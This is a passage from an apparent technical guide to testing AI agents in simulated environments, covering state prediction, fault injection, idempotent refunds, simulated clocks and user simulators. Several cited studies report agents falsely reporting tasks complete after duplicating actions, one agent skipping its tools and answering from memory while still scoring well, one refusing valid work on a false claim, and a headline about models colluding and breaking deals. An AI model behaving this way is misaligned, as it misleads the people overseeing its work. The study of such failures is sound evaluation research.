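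| GPT | 22.7 → 22.7 | 42.0 → 42.0 | 74.5 → 72.3 |
| Gemini | 22.7 → 24.0 | 42.0 → 43.0 | 74.0 → 84.0 |
| Claude | 17.3 → 19.7 | 37.8 → 39.8 | 25.5 → 65.3 |
| MiniMax | 22.7 → 22.3 | 41.8 → 41.8 | 33.0 → 33.5 |
| GLM | 21.3 → 22.0 | 41.0 → 41.3 | 80.5 → 79.3 |

DeepSeek improved by nine points on calls that change state, but it had the lowest starting score. No other model gained more than 2.4 points.

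### Why the scores fall

These scores are very low, partly because the marking requires exact matches. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, matched only 15% of the replies to failed calls, mainly because it returned the error message without the structure around it. This lowers feedback match but does not affect state match.

State match is also strict because a single wrong value fails the whole sample. For example, the `verify_otp` call checks a one-time password and must update five fields, including a timestamp. Qwen found all five fields but set the timestamp 34 seconds too late. Five other models got three fields right, and GPT-5.4 predicted no changes. All seven scored zero, though Qwen's error would be harmless in many environments.

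More changes also give the model more chances to make an error, and one error fails the whole state match. On the larger set, Gemini's state match was 81% for one change. If each further change were equally easy and independent, it would score about 66% (0.81²) for two changes and 35% (0.81⁵) for five. It actually scored 39% and 5%, so all-or-nothing marking explains only part of the drop.

Some of the remaining failures involve values that depend on the clock. The correct timestamp depends on ξ, which the model did not receive, so even a more capable model could not have predicted it. The same applies to record numbers that the code generates from the current time. Liu and colleagues found such values in 23 to 28% of the failures with three or more changes, for the six models they list.

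Their counts put an upper limit on how much clock values could affect the scores. GPT-5.4 got 48 of the 250 calls with three or more changes right, and about 57 of its 202 failures involved a clock value. If the clock value were the only error in all 57, excusing it would raise the score from 19% to 42%. The same calculation gives between 30% and 41% for the other five models. The real effect would be smaller, since many of those answers contained other errors too. Most of the failures did not involve a clock value.

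Many failures come from omitted side effects. `return_equipment` is similar to Ruth's refund: it updates four fields and creates one log record. Five models left out the log record. GPT-5.4 got all four fields right but could not predict the new record's key, which the code generates when it runs. In failures with three or more changes where the call should have added something new, the models omitted the addition 68 to 79% of the time.

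Other errors are harder to excuse. In one sample, DeepSeek refused to complete a task because it was "already completed", although the supplied state gave its status as "in progress". In another, four models rejected three valid wildlife observations, claiming that they had invalid coordinates or were duplicates.

The number of changes is also a rough guide to difficulty. Six models correctly blocked ten consecutive dates in a calendar, because they only had to repeat one pattern. Calls like this account for most of the recovery at seven changes in the original benchmark, and some groups with more than seven changes contain only four to six samples. The larger set supports the decline well, but exactly where the drop occurs is less certain.

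Training helps with the easier calls. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 6,230 examples, and its overall state match was 45.3%, higher than that of all seven larger models. Its score fell from 80% on calls that made a single change to 2% on calls that made five. Newer general models may also do better. A builder who wants to try one should include the clock time in its prompt and leave unpredictable identifiers out of the comparison. Ordinary code is still safer for anything like a refund.

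### Inferring the state from the episode

Coded environments take a lot of work to build, though. AppWorld, a benchmark with a set of simulated apps, needed about 60,000 lines of code for its engine alone. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less work, which PayPal developed for shopping and account services. The method replaces the database with a proxy state, a language model's best estimate of what the database would contain.

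For each scenario, the developers write down the customer's goal and facts, the starting records, the expected final state and how the agent should behave. One language model plays the customer and others imitate the tools. After every tool call, another model, the state tracker, reads the whole episode so far and writes out the proxy state. The next simulated tool reads this state before replying. When the conversation ends, a judge model compares the final proxy state and the agent's messages with what the scenario requires.

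The tracker works from the full history each time instead of editing its last answer. An early mistake can therefore disappear at the next step, so multiplying the error rates, as in the 20-update example, would be too pessimistic. But the tracker records a change only if the tool's reply reports success. If an imitated tool wrongly confirms a second refund, the tracker will probably record it, because there is no separate database to check the reply against.

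Chuang and colleagues had three people judge 50 of the tracker's intermediate states, and by majority vote 92% were correct. With only 50 cases, the true figure could plausibly be between about 81% and 97%. Replacing the tracker's model with the weaker GPT-4o raised the share of episodes with unsupported tool replies from 1.33% to 3.61%, which shows that tracking errors affect the tools' replies.

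They also compared the judge with two human experts on 50 conversations. Their main reported result is more than 90% agreement, but agreement varied by question. They report that all three raters agreed on whether a tool had invented something in 94.7% of cases, with the same figure for the simulated customer. The figure was 82.7% for whether the agent had completed the task, which is the score that matters most. However, complete agreement on 50 conversations could only give an even whole-number percentage. The reported figures would fit an average over the three pairs of raters.

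The choice of models for the simulator and judge also affects the scores. GPT-5 completed 85.8% of the tasks with one arrangement and 75.8% with another, and a smaller Qwen model's completion rate fell by almost 12 points. The five agents still finished in the same order under all three arrangements that Chuang and colleagues tried. Proxy states therefore look useful for comparing agents before the real tools are finished, provided that every agent faces the same simulator and judge. The completion rates depend too much on those models to predict how agents would perform with real customers.

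## Adding tool failures and partial answers

So far, the tools in Ruth's shop have answered every valid call correctly. Real tools sometimes time out, return half a record or show last week's data. Builders prepare an agent for this with fault injection, which means deliberately making chosen tool calls fail or return bad answers on a repeatable schedule. A tool imitated by a model may also make mistakes by accident, but a tester cannot easily count those mistakes or repeat them for the next agent.

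### What the agent sees

Some tool faults are much easier to notice than others. An explicit error, such as "request timed out", is the easiest. A truncated or out-of-date reply is harder to notice because it can look normal. The hardest is a complete, correctly formatted reply that contains a plausible but false value.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a benchmark of how agents cope with unreliable tools, lists eight types of fault. The last column of the table below applies each to Ruth's return.

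| Category | Fault | Typical cause | What Ruth's agent might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Transient timeout | A spike in response time | "Request timed out" |
| Network | Connection reset | A load balancer | "Connection closed" |
| Rate limit | Soft limit | Too many requests | "Try again later" |
| Rate limit | Hard limit | A suspended account | "Account suspended" |
| Data | Partial response | A truncated reply | Order 5012 with the kettle but no lamp |
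| Data | Schema drift | A mismatch between software versions | The item number under an unfamiliar field name |
| Data | Stale data | An outdated cache | Order 5012 still in transit, a week after delivery |
| Data | Empty response | A search with no results | No orders for Ruth's e-mail address |

Stale data is the only plausible wrong answer on this list, so a builder should add others. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) creates them by shifting a number by 20 to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. In the shop, `get_order` might give the lamp's price as $35 instead of $25, and the agent would promise Ruth too much money.

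Agents can miss such an error even when they have the evidence to detect it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) changed round-trip reservations in τ-bench so that the return flight left before the outbound one. The agents ran on two DeepSeek models, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Both dates were in the same reply, but the agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs.

### How long the fault lasts

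A fault can affect a single call, come and go, or last until somebody repairs the tool. How long it lasts determines whether trying again helps, so the builder has to decide in advance what a retry will return. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a retry after a timeout succeeds half the time, while a missing file stays missing and a corrupted reply comes back with the same corruption.

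*AgentCheck* (Mazumder, 2026) shows why a test needs both kinds of fault. The program records an agent's run with its real tools, then repeats the run with one of 12 faults added to a recorded reply. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Adding automatic retries to the weakest agent raised its success on timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. On stale data, it still succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, because retrying returned the same old value.

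Matching the response to the fault can work better than simply retrying. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, built a controller that chooses a response to suit the failure, such as repairing a bad argument or fetching fresh data. With one recovery attempt allowed per task, it completed 94.0% of tasks, against 85.3% for a controller that only retried. Their main test had 100 tasks and predictable tools, so the advantage may be smaller when tools are less predictable.

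### Placing the fault

The usual way to inject a fault is to put a wrapper, a small program, between the agent and its tools. The wrapper can act before or after the tool runs, and the timing matters a great deal for calls that change the world state, as these four ways of disturbing Ruth's $25 refund show.

| What the wrapper does | Was the refund made? | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the call and returns an error | No | A timeout |
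| Runs the tool and discards its reply | Yes | A timeout |
| Runs the tool and alters its reply | Yes | Confirmation of a $35 refund |
| Blocks the call and returns a normal reply | No | Confirmation of a $25 refund |

Gupta's wrapper uses two of these methods. For faults that a retry can fix, it returns an error without running the tool. For other faults, it runs the tool and alters the reply. It therefore never produces the case in the second row, where the refund goes through but the agent gets no reply.

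The builder also has to choose which call will fail. A precise rule identifies the call by its tool and arguments, such as the first `issue_refund` call for order 5012. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) uses this kind of rule, so every model faces the same fault at the same point in its work. Kraishan instead waits until halfway through the user's turns, then injects one fault into the next suitable call.

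Another option is to give every call the same probability p of failing. An episode with n calls then meets at least one fault with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ruth's return takes three calls, so with p = 0.1 it has at least one fault 27% of the time. An episode with 12 calls has at least one 72% of the time, so lower scores on longer tasks may only reflect the extra faults. The builder would have to lower p to about 0.026 to give the 12-call episode the same 27% chance. Injecting exactly one fault per episode avoids the problem.

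Some agents also make more calls than others on the same task, which exposes them to more faults. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), one type of agent met an average of 8.6 faults per run, while two others met 2.3 and 1.8. An agent that checks its work carefully could score worse simply because checking takes extra calls.

Random faults need a seed, a starting number that makes the random generator produce the same sequence each time. Two agents tested with the same seed can still face different faults. If the wrapper draws a random number at every call, one extra lookup shifts all the later draws. Builders can prevent this by choosing the faulty calls before the episode starts or by giving each tool its own random sequence.

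### Confirming that the fault fired

A planned fault may never happen. Two of Kraishan's faults each affected a particular tool. He chose tools that a correct solution would use, but these faults fired in only 71% and 74% of trials because the agents in the other trials never called the tool at the right time. Counting those trials as successful recoveries would have overstated how well the agents recovered. Kraishan excluded all 226 trials in which the fault did not fire, which left 1,694 of 1,920. This is the right correction, but it means the agents' choices partly determined which trials he analysed.

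The log can also show that a fault schedule is not working as planned. Iannillo and colleagues gave intermittent faults 8% of the weight in their random selection, but only 6 of the 1,905 faults that fired were intermittent, so their results provide almost no evidence about this type of fault. After the wrapper selected an intermittent fault, each call had only a small chance of triggering it, while a permanent fault fired on every matching call once it had started.

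A builder should test the wrapper before running any agents. Kraishan's checks confirm that fault-free runs contain no injected faults, that each planned fault fires exactly once, and that an altered reply does not change the stored records. If the records changed too, the run would test how an agent handles a wrong world state rather than a wrong answer.

### Loud and quiet failures

Kraishan used these methods to compare loud failures, which come with an error message, with quiet ones, which do not. He took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with working simulated tools for jobs such as booking travel and managing files. He tested six models on them: Claude Haiku 4.5, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen3 model, each in versions with and without extended reasoning. He analysed 1,694 trials, including 384 without a fault.

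| Injected fault | Agent treated the reply as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Overall, the agents noticed 91.3% of the loud failures but only 58.8% of the quiet ones. Even the second figure overstates how well they detect quiet failures, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded. A language model read what the agents wrote and judged whether they had reported a problem. It agreed with Kraishan's labels 85.9% of the time, which is good enough to support the 32-point gap between loud and quiet failures.

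The first row is the baseline for the recovery column. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, because models act differently from run to run. Compared with this baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. A tester who expected every run to match would have blamed the other three faults for differences that also occur in fault-free runs.

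The 60.4% for wrong values is less reassuring than it looks, because an agent can read the wrong price and repeat it to Ruth while the records still end up correct. Comparing databases will miss that error, so the test also has to check what the agent told the customer.

Neither reasoning nor an instruction to check results helped. The reasoning versions detected 9.3 points fewer faults than their counterparts. They changed their next action more often, but did not recover more often. Kraishan also told the two Claude versions to check every result briefly, which made no measurable difference. These models are small or older, so newer ones may do better, but the flight-date result shows that the weakness has not disappeared.

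When an agent accepts a false reply, the tester should find out whether it had seen evidence to the contrary, because an agent that ignores evidence needs a different fix from one that never looks for it. He et al. blocked changes to flight reservations but told the agent that the changes had succeeded, as in the last row of the refund table. The agent acted on this false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. It had already seen the unchanged reservation in only 17 of those runs, saw it too late in 27, and never looked in 57. How often the agent checked the reservation first varied widely by model, from all 29 runs with GPT-5.6 Luna to none of the 30 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

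### When most faults are permanent

Iannillo and colleagues tested a much harsher mix of faults. Their program, MCP-Injector, works with any tool that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It can change a few characters, substitute wrong words, return the wrong type of data, return an error, delay a reply or never reply.

The frequency of each fault is based on 57,240 discussion threads from the GitHub pages of 1,774 MCP projects. A language model classified the failures that people reported in these threads. In the resulting mix, permanent faults received 91.3% of the weight and explicit errors received 71.2%.

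The experiment had 1,350 runs, which the researchers call cells:

2 models × 3 agent frameworks × 3 conditions × 25 tasks × 3 seeds = 1,350

The agents used gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two versions of the same open model with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. They called the tools directly in one condition. In the second, the calls passed through MCP-Injector unchanged, and in the third, MCP-Injector injected faults. Across 450 pairs of runs, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 with unchanged calls to 3.23 with faults.

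The larger model did no better under faults. It finished 91.1% of its runs, and the smaller one finished 95.6%, but this gap could be due to chance. The comparison covers only two models from one family, so it is weak evidence about the effect of model size in general.

Some high scores were also misleading. In one unit-conversion task, the agent skipped the tools, worked out every answer from memory and scored 9.3 for task completion. It had not recovered from a fault, and answering from memory would be dangerous with a customer's order. A test of recovery should therefore check that the agent used evidence from its tools.

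Gupta's faults did far less damage. He tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in 80 episodes for each of four fault settings. Agents passed 79 episodes with timeouts, 78 with partial replies, 77 with a mixture and 75 with rate limits. He concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but a difference of four episodes is too small to establish that. The tasks and scoring differ from those of Iannillo and colleagues, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, how long the faults last probably explains much of the difference, since Gupta's wrapper decides at random on each call whether to inject a fault, and a retry usually works.

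### A refund with no reply

The hardest fault to handle is one where the action succeeds but the agent receives an error message. Suppose the agent calls `issue_refund("5012", "L1")` for Ruth's lamp. The tool makes all five changes to the records, but the network loses the reply, so the agent receives only a timeout.

If the agent tries again and the tool does not check for an earlier refund, Ruth receives another $25. The log gains a second entry, R89, and the stock count includes a lamp that does not exist. A tool that caps refunds at the price of the returned items would reject the second call. The simulated tool should behave like the real one, because a safeguard that the shop lacks would hide the danger.

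The agent cannot avoid the problem by never retrying, because the same timeout could mean that the request never arrived and Ruth is still waiting for her money. A fair test includes both cases and gives the agent the same error message in each. Otherwise, an agent that always gives up would get a perfect score for avoiding double payments.

An agent should check the order or the refund log before trying again. Li tested whether agents do this in LIMBO, a sandbox with six simulated services, including billing, e-mail and software deployment. The instructions told the agents to perform every action exactly once. LIMBO's refund tool is safe to repeat, so the duplicates came from other actions, such as sending an e-mail twice.

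When an action succeeded but the reply timed out, six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes. Two weaker models did so in 18%. When the service returned a server error instead of timing out, the rates rose to 8% for the leading models and 47% for the weaker ones.

Checking the log before retrying doesn't prevent duplicates if the original request is still in transit. The agent finds no refund in the log and sends a second request, and then both go through. The six leading models duplicated the action in 56% of these episodes.

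Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this. Until a delayed request arrives, every lookup gives the same result as if the request had been lost. An agent that eventually resends lost requests will therefore also resend a delayed one if the delay is long enough. It can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long before checking.

The agents rarely realised what had happened. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, they reported that the task was complete. The environment therefore needs its own log of every action that took effect, including any that the agent later reversed.

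### Idempotency and recovery

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. In the notation used earlier, with T giving the new state:

T(T(s, a), a) = T(s, a)

Setting an order's status to "returned" is idempotent, because doing it twice leaves the same status, but paying $25 to a card twice sends $50. A service can make the payment safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent sends with the request. If Ruth's refund request carries the key `refund-5012-L1`, the shop pays the refund and records the key. If the same key arrives again, the shop returns the original confirmation without making another payment.

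This works even when the first request is slow, because whichever copy arrives second has no effect. Li gave four models a version of LIMBO in which every action that was unsafe to repeat accepted a key. Duplicates from slow requests fell from 61% to 9%. None occurred in the 432 cases where the agent resent a request with its original key. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent no key the first time or had made up a new key for the retry.

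Xu (2026) argues in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* that recovering from a lost reply takes more than preventing duplicates. It also requires finding out whether the action happened and finishing the job. Xu tested this with a runtime, the program that carries out an agent's tool calls. The runtime can keep a durable record of each action, use idempotency keys and, after a failure, check the target system to see what happened, a step Xu calls reconciliation.

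Xu recorded 96 responses from two language models to 24 invented cases, such as updating a support ticket. He then replayed them through different versions of the runtime while injecting crashes, lost replies and other faults. The main experiment had 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. A follow-up experiment looked specifically at lost and delayed replies, with these results for 100 trials of each version on Linux:

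| Version of the runtime | Action repeated | Outcome left unclear | Eventually succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler versions | 66 | 100 | 0 |
| Records and idempotency, without reconciliation | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Records, idempotency and reconciliation | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The middle row is Xu's main evidence. The runtime never repeated an action, but it never determined whether the action had succeeded. In the shop, Ruth would not be refunded twice, but the agent could not tell her whether her money was on its way.

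This result depends partly on Xu's runtime, which reports the outcome of an unfinished action as unclear and does not resend the request. Li shows that resending the request with the same idempotency key until a reply arrives is enough to learn the outcome, provided that the service returns the original result. Both findings can be true, because idempotency makes resending safe, but the agent or its runtime still has to do it and must have kept the key. If it lost the key in a crash, it needs another way to look up the action.

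Xu's preprint has not been peer reviewed. The fault trials used no live agent, so the results measure how the runtime behaves, not how often a model would retry. The 100 trials also reuse a small set of cases, which makes the clean split between 0 and 100 less impressive than it appears.

### Fault rates in tests and in production

None of these experiments estimates how often agents will fail in real use. Gupta set fault rates of 7.5%, 17.5% and 27.5% of calls for light, medium and heavy stress, without citing measurements from working services. Kraishan aimed for one fault in every faulty trial, and Li attached faults to chosen actions. MCP-Injector bases its mix of faults on real GitHub reports, but people seldom report faults that disappear on their own. Iannillo and colleagues therefore describe it as a stress test and state that it does not represent failure rates in operation.

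High fault rates are still useful, because rare failures would otherwise take too many runs to observe. A builder can measure how the agent handles each fault in the simulation and take the frequency of that fault from the real system's logs. Suppose the logs show that 1 refund in 1,000 goes through without a reply, and the agent pays twice in 18% of the simulated cases. The expected rate of double payments is

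0.001 × 0.18 = 0.00018

or 18 in every 100,000 refunds. The estimate is only as good as the match between the simulated fault and the real one. Lost replies are also easy to undercount, since the shop's own log may record them as ordinary successes.

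## Modelling time, delays and outside events

A tool can be slow without failing. A courier may need a week to return Ruth's lamp to the warehouse, and a supplier may answer an e-mail the next morning. Meanwhile, other people place orders and change the records the agent is using. To test how an agent handles these delays and changes, the environment needs a clock that advances, unlike the fixed time in τ-bench's airline policy.

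The main choice is whether the simulated world pauses while the agent thinks or keeps running. A world that pauses is easier to build and makes tests easier to repeat, but an agent can think for ten minutes without being penalized for the delay.

### A world that waits

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent a simulated vending machine and $500, and charges it $2 a day. Each tool call moves the clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool. The agent can also skip to the next day. Every morning it learns what customers bought and whether suppliers have replied. Its orders arrive a few days after it places them.

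In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mishandled even these ordinary delays. It treated its orders as delivered while they were still on the way, tried to restock the machine with goods it did not have, and eventually decided to close the business.

Backlund and Petersson ended each run after 2,000 messages, so agents that used different tools reached different dates, and those that got through more simulated days had more time to sell. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that lasts one simulated year for every agent and adds late and failed deliveries. In a year-long contest between vending machines run by three models, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

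Waiting worlds can also let events reach an agent during the day. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents run coffee firms that trade with one another for 90 simulated days. Each business command takes 30 simulated minutes of a ten-hour day, so an agent can issue at most 20 a day. An incoming offer wakes an idle agent. When two firms act in the same simulated minute, a seeded random order determines which goes first.

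Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $15,925 over three runs and GPT-6 Astra $14,369, a gap smaller than the variation between Sonnet's runs. Both used their highest reasoning setting, which costs money but takes no simulated time. The results therefore don't show how either model would do if its rivals could trade while it was thinking.

### A world that keeps going

*ARE* (Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Agents Research Environments, a platform on which the simulated world changes while the agent works. It consists of apps, such as e-mail and a calendar, that store their own data and provide tools for reading or changing it. Everything that happens is an event, whether the agent sends a message or a shop cancels an order.

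Events wait in a queue ordered by time. The builder can give an event a fixed time or make it depend on other events, and it runs only after all of those have finished. The dependencies form a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows lead from earlier events to later ones and never loop back. In an invented example, a courier offers to collect Ruth's lamp:

| Event | When it runs |
|---|---|
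| The courier offers a collection | At the start |
| The offer expires | 60 seconds after the offer, unless the agent has booked it |
| The driver confirms | 20 seconds after the booking |
| The shop sends Ruth a label | After the driver has confirmed and the shop has accepted the return |

An outside event changes the state without any action by the agent. If an event e happens while the agent is choosing an action a, then

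s₁ = T(s₀, e)

s₂ = T(s₁, a)

The agent chooses action a based on what it knows about state s₀, but the tool carries it out in state s₁. If the simulated world changes only when the agent acts, nothing happens between the choice and its execution.

ARE's notification setting determines which events the agent is told about automatically. The lowest setting notifies it only of messages from the user. The medium setting adds events such as e-mail replies and cancelled orders, and the highest adds everything else, such as new products in a shop. The agent can still find other changes by opening the right app.

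Notifications reach the agent at the start of its next step, so they cannot interrupt its reasoning. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) presents software that lets a model take in new events while it is still reasoning, without training it for the task.

To account for thinking time, ARE stops its clock when it sends a request to the language model and measures how long the model takes to generate its answer. It then moves the clock forward by that amount. The clock also stops between turns, while the agent waits for the user.

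### One offer, three clock rules

Suppose the agent must check the courier's price before accepting the 60-second offer. It thinks for 10 seconds, the search takes 25 seconds, and it thinks for another 30 seconds before booking. The agent misses the collection if the clock counts both thinking and search time, which total 65 seconds, but gets it if the clock counts only one of them.

| Clock rule | First decision | Search | Second decision | Time of booking | Result |
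|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only tools take time | 0 s | 25 s | 0 s | 25 s | Booked |
| Each decision takes 1 s | 1 s | 25 s | 1 s | 27 s | Booked |
| Thinking takes its real time | 10 s | 25 s | 30 s | 65 s | Expired 5 s earlier |

The simulated clock must also advance in steps short enough for agents to meet the deadlines. In Vending-Bench, every tool call takes at least 5 minutes, so an agent that searched first would miss this offer.

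With the third rule, a busy server can change the result. Suppose the agent's 40 seconds of thinking produce 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), at 25 tokens per second. At 30 tokens per second, the same thinking would take 33 seconds, and the agent would book after 58 seconds. Only one of the two runs would pass, even though the model and its answer would be identical.

ARE's default clock leaves out time lost to repeated server errors. It includes time lost to slow generation, because it measures time from the tester's side. Andrews and colleagues also tried running the test in real time, and commercial models scored lower, largely because their providers limited the number of requests. They excluded those results because they could not reproduce them.

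### How Gaia2 checks actions and timing

Gaia2 is a benchmark built on ARE in which the agent works on a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026, *GAIA2*). People wrote 800 scenarios, 160 for each of five categories. The team then made two new versions of 160 of these scenarios, one with added noise and one in which other agents control the apps, bringing the total to 1,120.

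For each scenario, the annotators wrote down the smallest set of changes that solves the task. The agent may make any number of lookups, but its changes must match this list. The checking program uses ordinary code to compare exact values, such as an e-mail's ID, and a language model to judge free text. It also checks that actions come in the required order.

This method catches an agent that adds a meeting in the wrong place and corrects it later, which a comparison of final databases would miss. But it can fail an agent for a reasonable alternative, such as sending a message through a different app from the one on the list. On 450 runs, the program's judgements matched human labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model that judged the whole run by itself.

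An agent may take a timed action up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. Annotators record an action due "immediately" as due 2 seconds after the triggering event, so the agent has 27 seconds to react. An agent that spends half a minute reasoning will miss this deadline even if its action is correct.

### Strong reasoning and timely action

The table shows the percentage of scenarios solved, averaged over three runs. GPT-5 appears at three reasoning settings.

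| Category | What the agent must do | GPT-5 minimal | GPT-5 low | GPT-5 high | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make many changes | 31.9 | 52.7 | 69.2 | 57.9 | 39.2 |
| Search | Combine facts from several apps | 26.2 | 64.2 | 79.6 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| Ambiguity | Notice unclear or impossible requests | 20.6 | 39.6 | 51.9 | 24.2 | 18.1 |
| Adaptability | Change plans after a reply or cancellation | 19.2 | 30.2 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
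| Time | Act at the right moment | 5.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| Noise | Handle tool errors and irrelevant events | 13.1 | 28.3 | 35.4 | 27.7 | 20.4 |
| Agent2Agent | Work through agents that control the apps | 11.5 | 24.6 | 17.9 | 27.9 | 20.4 |
| Overall | | 18.2 | 34.6 | 42.1 | 34.8 | 25.8 |

More reasoning improved GPT-5's score in the first four categories but lowered its Time score from 5.2% to zero. To find out why, Froger and colleagues repeated the Time scenarios with a clock that counted each action as one second. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting then solved 34.4%, so it had failed about a third of the scenarios only because it acted too late. Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

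Slow thinking is only part of the problem, since GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the scenarios when thinking took almost no simulated time. Extra reasoning also doesn't always make an agent late. With extended thinking, Claude 4 Sonnet scored slightly higher in every category, including Time, where it scored 8.5%. It wrote more at each step but needed fewer steps.

The agents could make only one tool call at a time, which might have held them back in scenarios that need several actions at once. Froger and colleagues tested this by allowing parallel calls. Time scores changed by no more than 1.5 points, so the limit was probably not the main obstacle.

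These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The *GAIA2* slides for ICLR 2026 still listed GPT-5's 42% as the best overall score.

Agents also struggle with delayed information in more recent benchmarks. In *AsyncTool* (2026), agents work on several tasks at once and should make progress on other tasks while they wait for a tool, but the delays clearly lowered their performance. *Async-RBench* (2026) tests a main agent that keeps working while its helper agents run. All nine agents tested completed fewer tasks when results arrived one by one than when they came in batches. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plan after every result helped only slightly.

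### Choosing the delays

A builder who gives every simulated search the same 25-second delay will miss the failures that occasional slow searches cause. Suppose an agent has 60 seconds to book a courier, and must run one search and think for 30 seconds. With a fixed delay, it always books after 55 seconds. If delays vary, it will fail whenever the search takes more than 30 seconds, which can happen often even when the average is still 25.

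*Learning to Wait* (2025) draws its delays from Gamma distributions, which suit jobs made up of several stages, such as starting a container. If the search has four stages that each take a random time averaging 6.25 seconds (independent and exponentially distributed), the chance that the total delay D exceeds 30 seconds is

P(D > 30) = e^(−4.8) × (1 + 4.8 + 4.8²/2 + 4.8³/6) ≈ 0.29

The agent would therefore miss the offer in 29% of episodes. A tool's delays are best taken from the real system's logs. If the logs are too sparse, a builder can fit a distribution to them, but should check that it reproduces the slow calls as well as the average. A builder cannot tell from the average alone how often an agent will miss a deadline. Delays long enough to trigger a timeout belong with the faults in the previous section.

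As with random faults, the builder should draw the delays before the episode starts and store them separately for each tool.

### Fast-forwarding through idle time

Ruth's lamp might take a week to reach the warehouse, which is too long for a test to run. In ARE, an agent can call a tool that waits for a set time or until the next notification. The simulation then jumps from one scheduled event to the next, so a scenario that spans hours can finish in minutes.

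When a simulator fast-forwards through a wait, it must still run every event that happens in between. Suppose the agent starts waiting on 12 May for a lamp due on 20 May. If a courier reports damage on 15 May, the report has to change the records and, if the notification settings allow it, wake the agent. A builder can check this by running a short scenario with scripted actions twice, once in real time and once with fast-forwarding. The two event logs should be identical.

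### Making the timing repeatable

To keep server load out of the score, a builder can calculate thinking time from the length of the model's output instead of measuring it during the test:

t = c + n / v

Here c is a fixed delay for each request, n is the number of tokens the model generates, including its reasoning, and v is the model's speed in tokens per second. The builder measures c and v for each model beforehand and keeps them fixed. Rerunning the test with a lower v shows how the agent would do when the model's servers are busy.

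Some agents reason in several parallel branches, so adding up all their tokens would overstate the time they take. *The Era of Agentic Organization* (2025) uses critical-path latency, which counts only the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. This measure does not depend on the hardware or the server.

A simulator can also tie an outside event to the agent's progress instead of the clock. *Async-RBench* delivers each result when the task reaches a chosen state, because natural arrival times are hard to reproduce. In the courier example, the offer could expire as soon as the agent finishes its search, so every agent would have to deal with an expired offer. This is a good way to test how agents react to a change, but not whether they are fast enough.

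### Do simulated delays match real ones?

The evidence in these studies is thin. ARE's thinking times were measured, but only for one model on one provider's servers at the time of the test. Vending-Bench's four durations are round numbers assigned to types of tool. *Learning to Wait* argues that Gamma distributions resemble real operations with several stages, but acknowledges that they leave out network jitter and jobs that the system interrupts to make room for others.

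Builders can check simulated delays by recording how long each real tool call takes and comparing the median and the slowest 5% with the simulated values. They should also check whether slow calls come in groups. On an overloaded system, a slow search often precedes a slow booking, and a simulator that draws each delay independently will produce these groups too rarely.

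## Writing and checking a simulated user

In the examples so far, Ruth gave her e-mail address when the agent asked for it, returned only the lamp and left once the agent had confirmed the refund. A language model playing Ruth won't always follow its instructions this well. Mehri, Yang and colleagues found in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) that simulated users failed on 10 to 40% of the items in their instructions.

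They also sorted the failures from about 50 conversations, using two small models. In a third of the failures, the simulated user confused parts of its goal, for example by returning two items when it should have returned one and exchanged the other. In another 23%, it contradicted a stated fact or limit, and in 21% it ended the conversation too early or never ended it. In the rest, it ran out of turns or got stuck on one request and neglected the others.

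### The user blueprint

A good blueprint settles these matters before the episode starts. This one is for Ruth's return, with a faulty reply for each rule.

| Part | Instruction to the model playing Ruth | A reply that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Return the lamp and keep the kettle | "I'd like to send both of them back." |
| Known facts | Her name, her e-mail address, that both items came a week ago, and that the lamp is too dim | "The lamp came in January." |
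| Unknown facts | The order number, the item numbers and the shop's return rules | "It's order 5021." |
| Manner | Friendly, brief and new to online returns | "I'd be happy to help you process this return!" |
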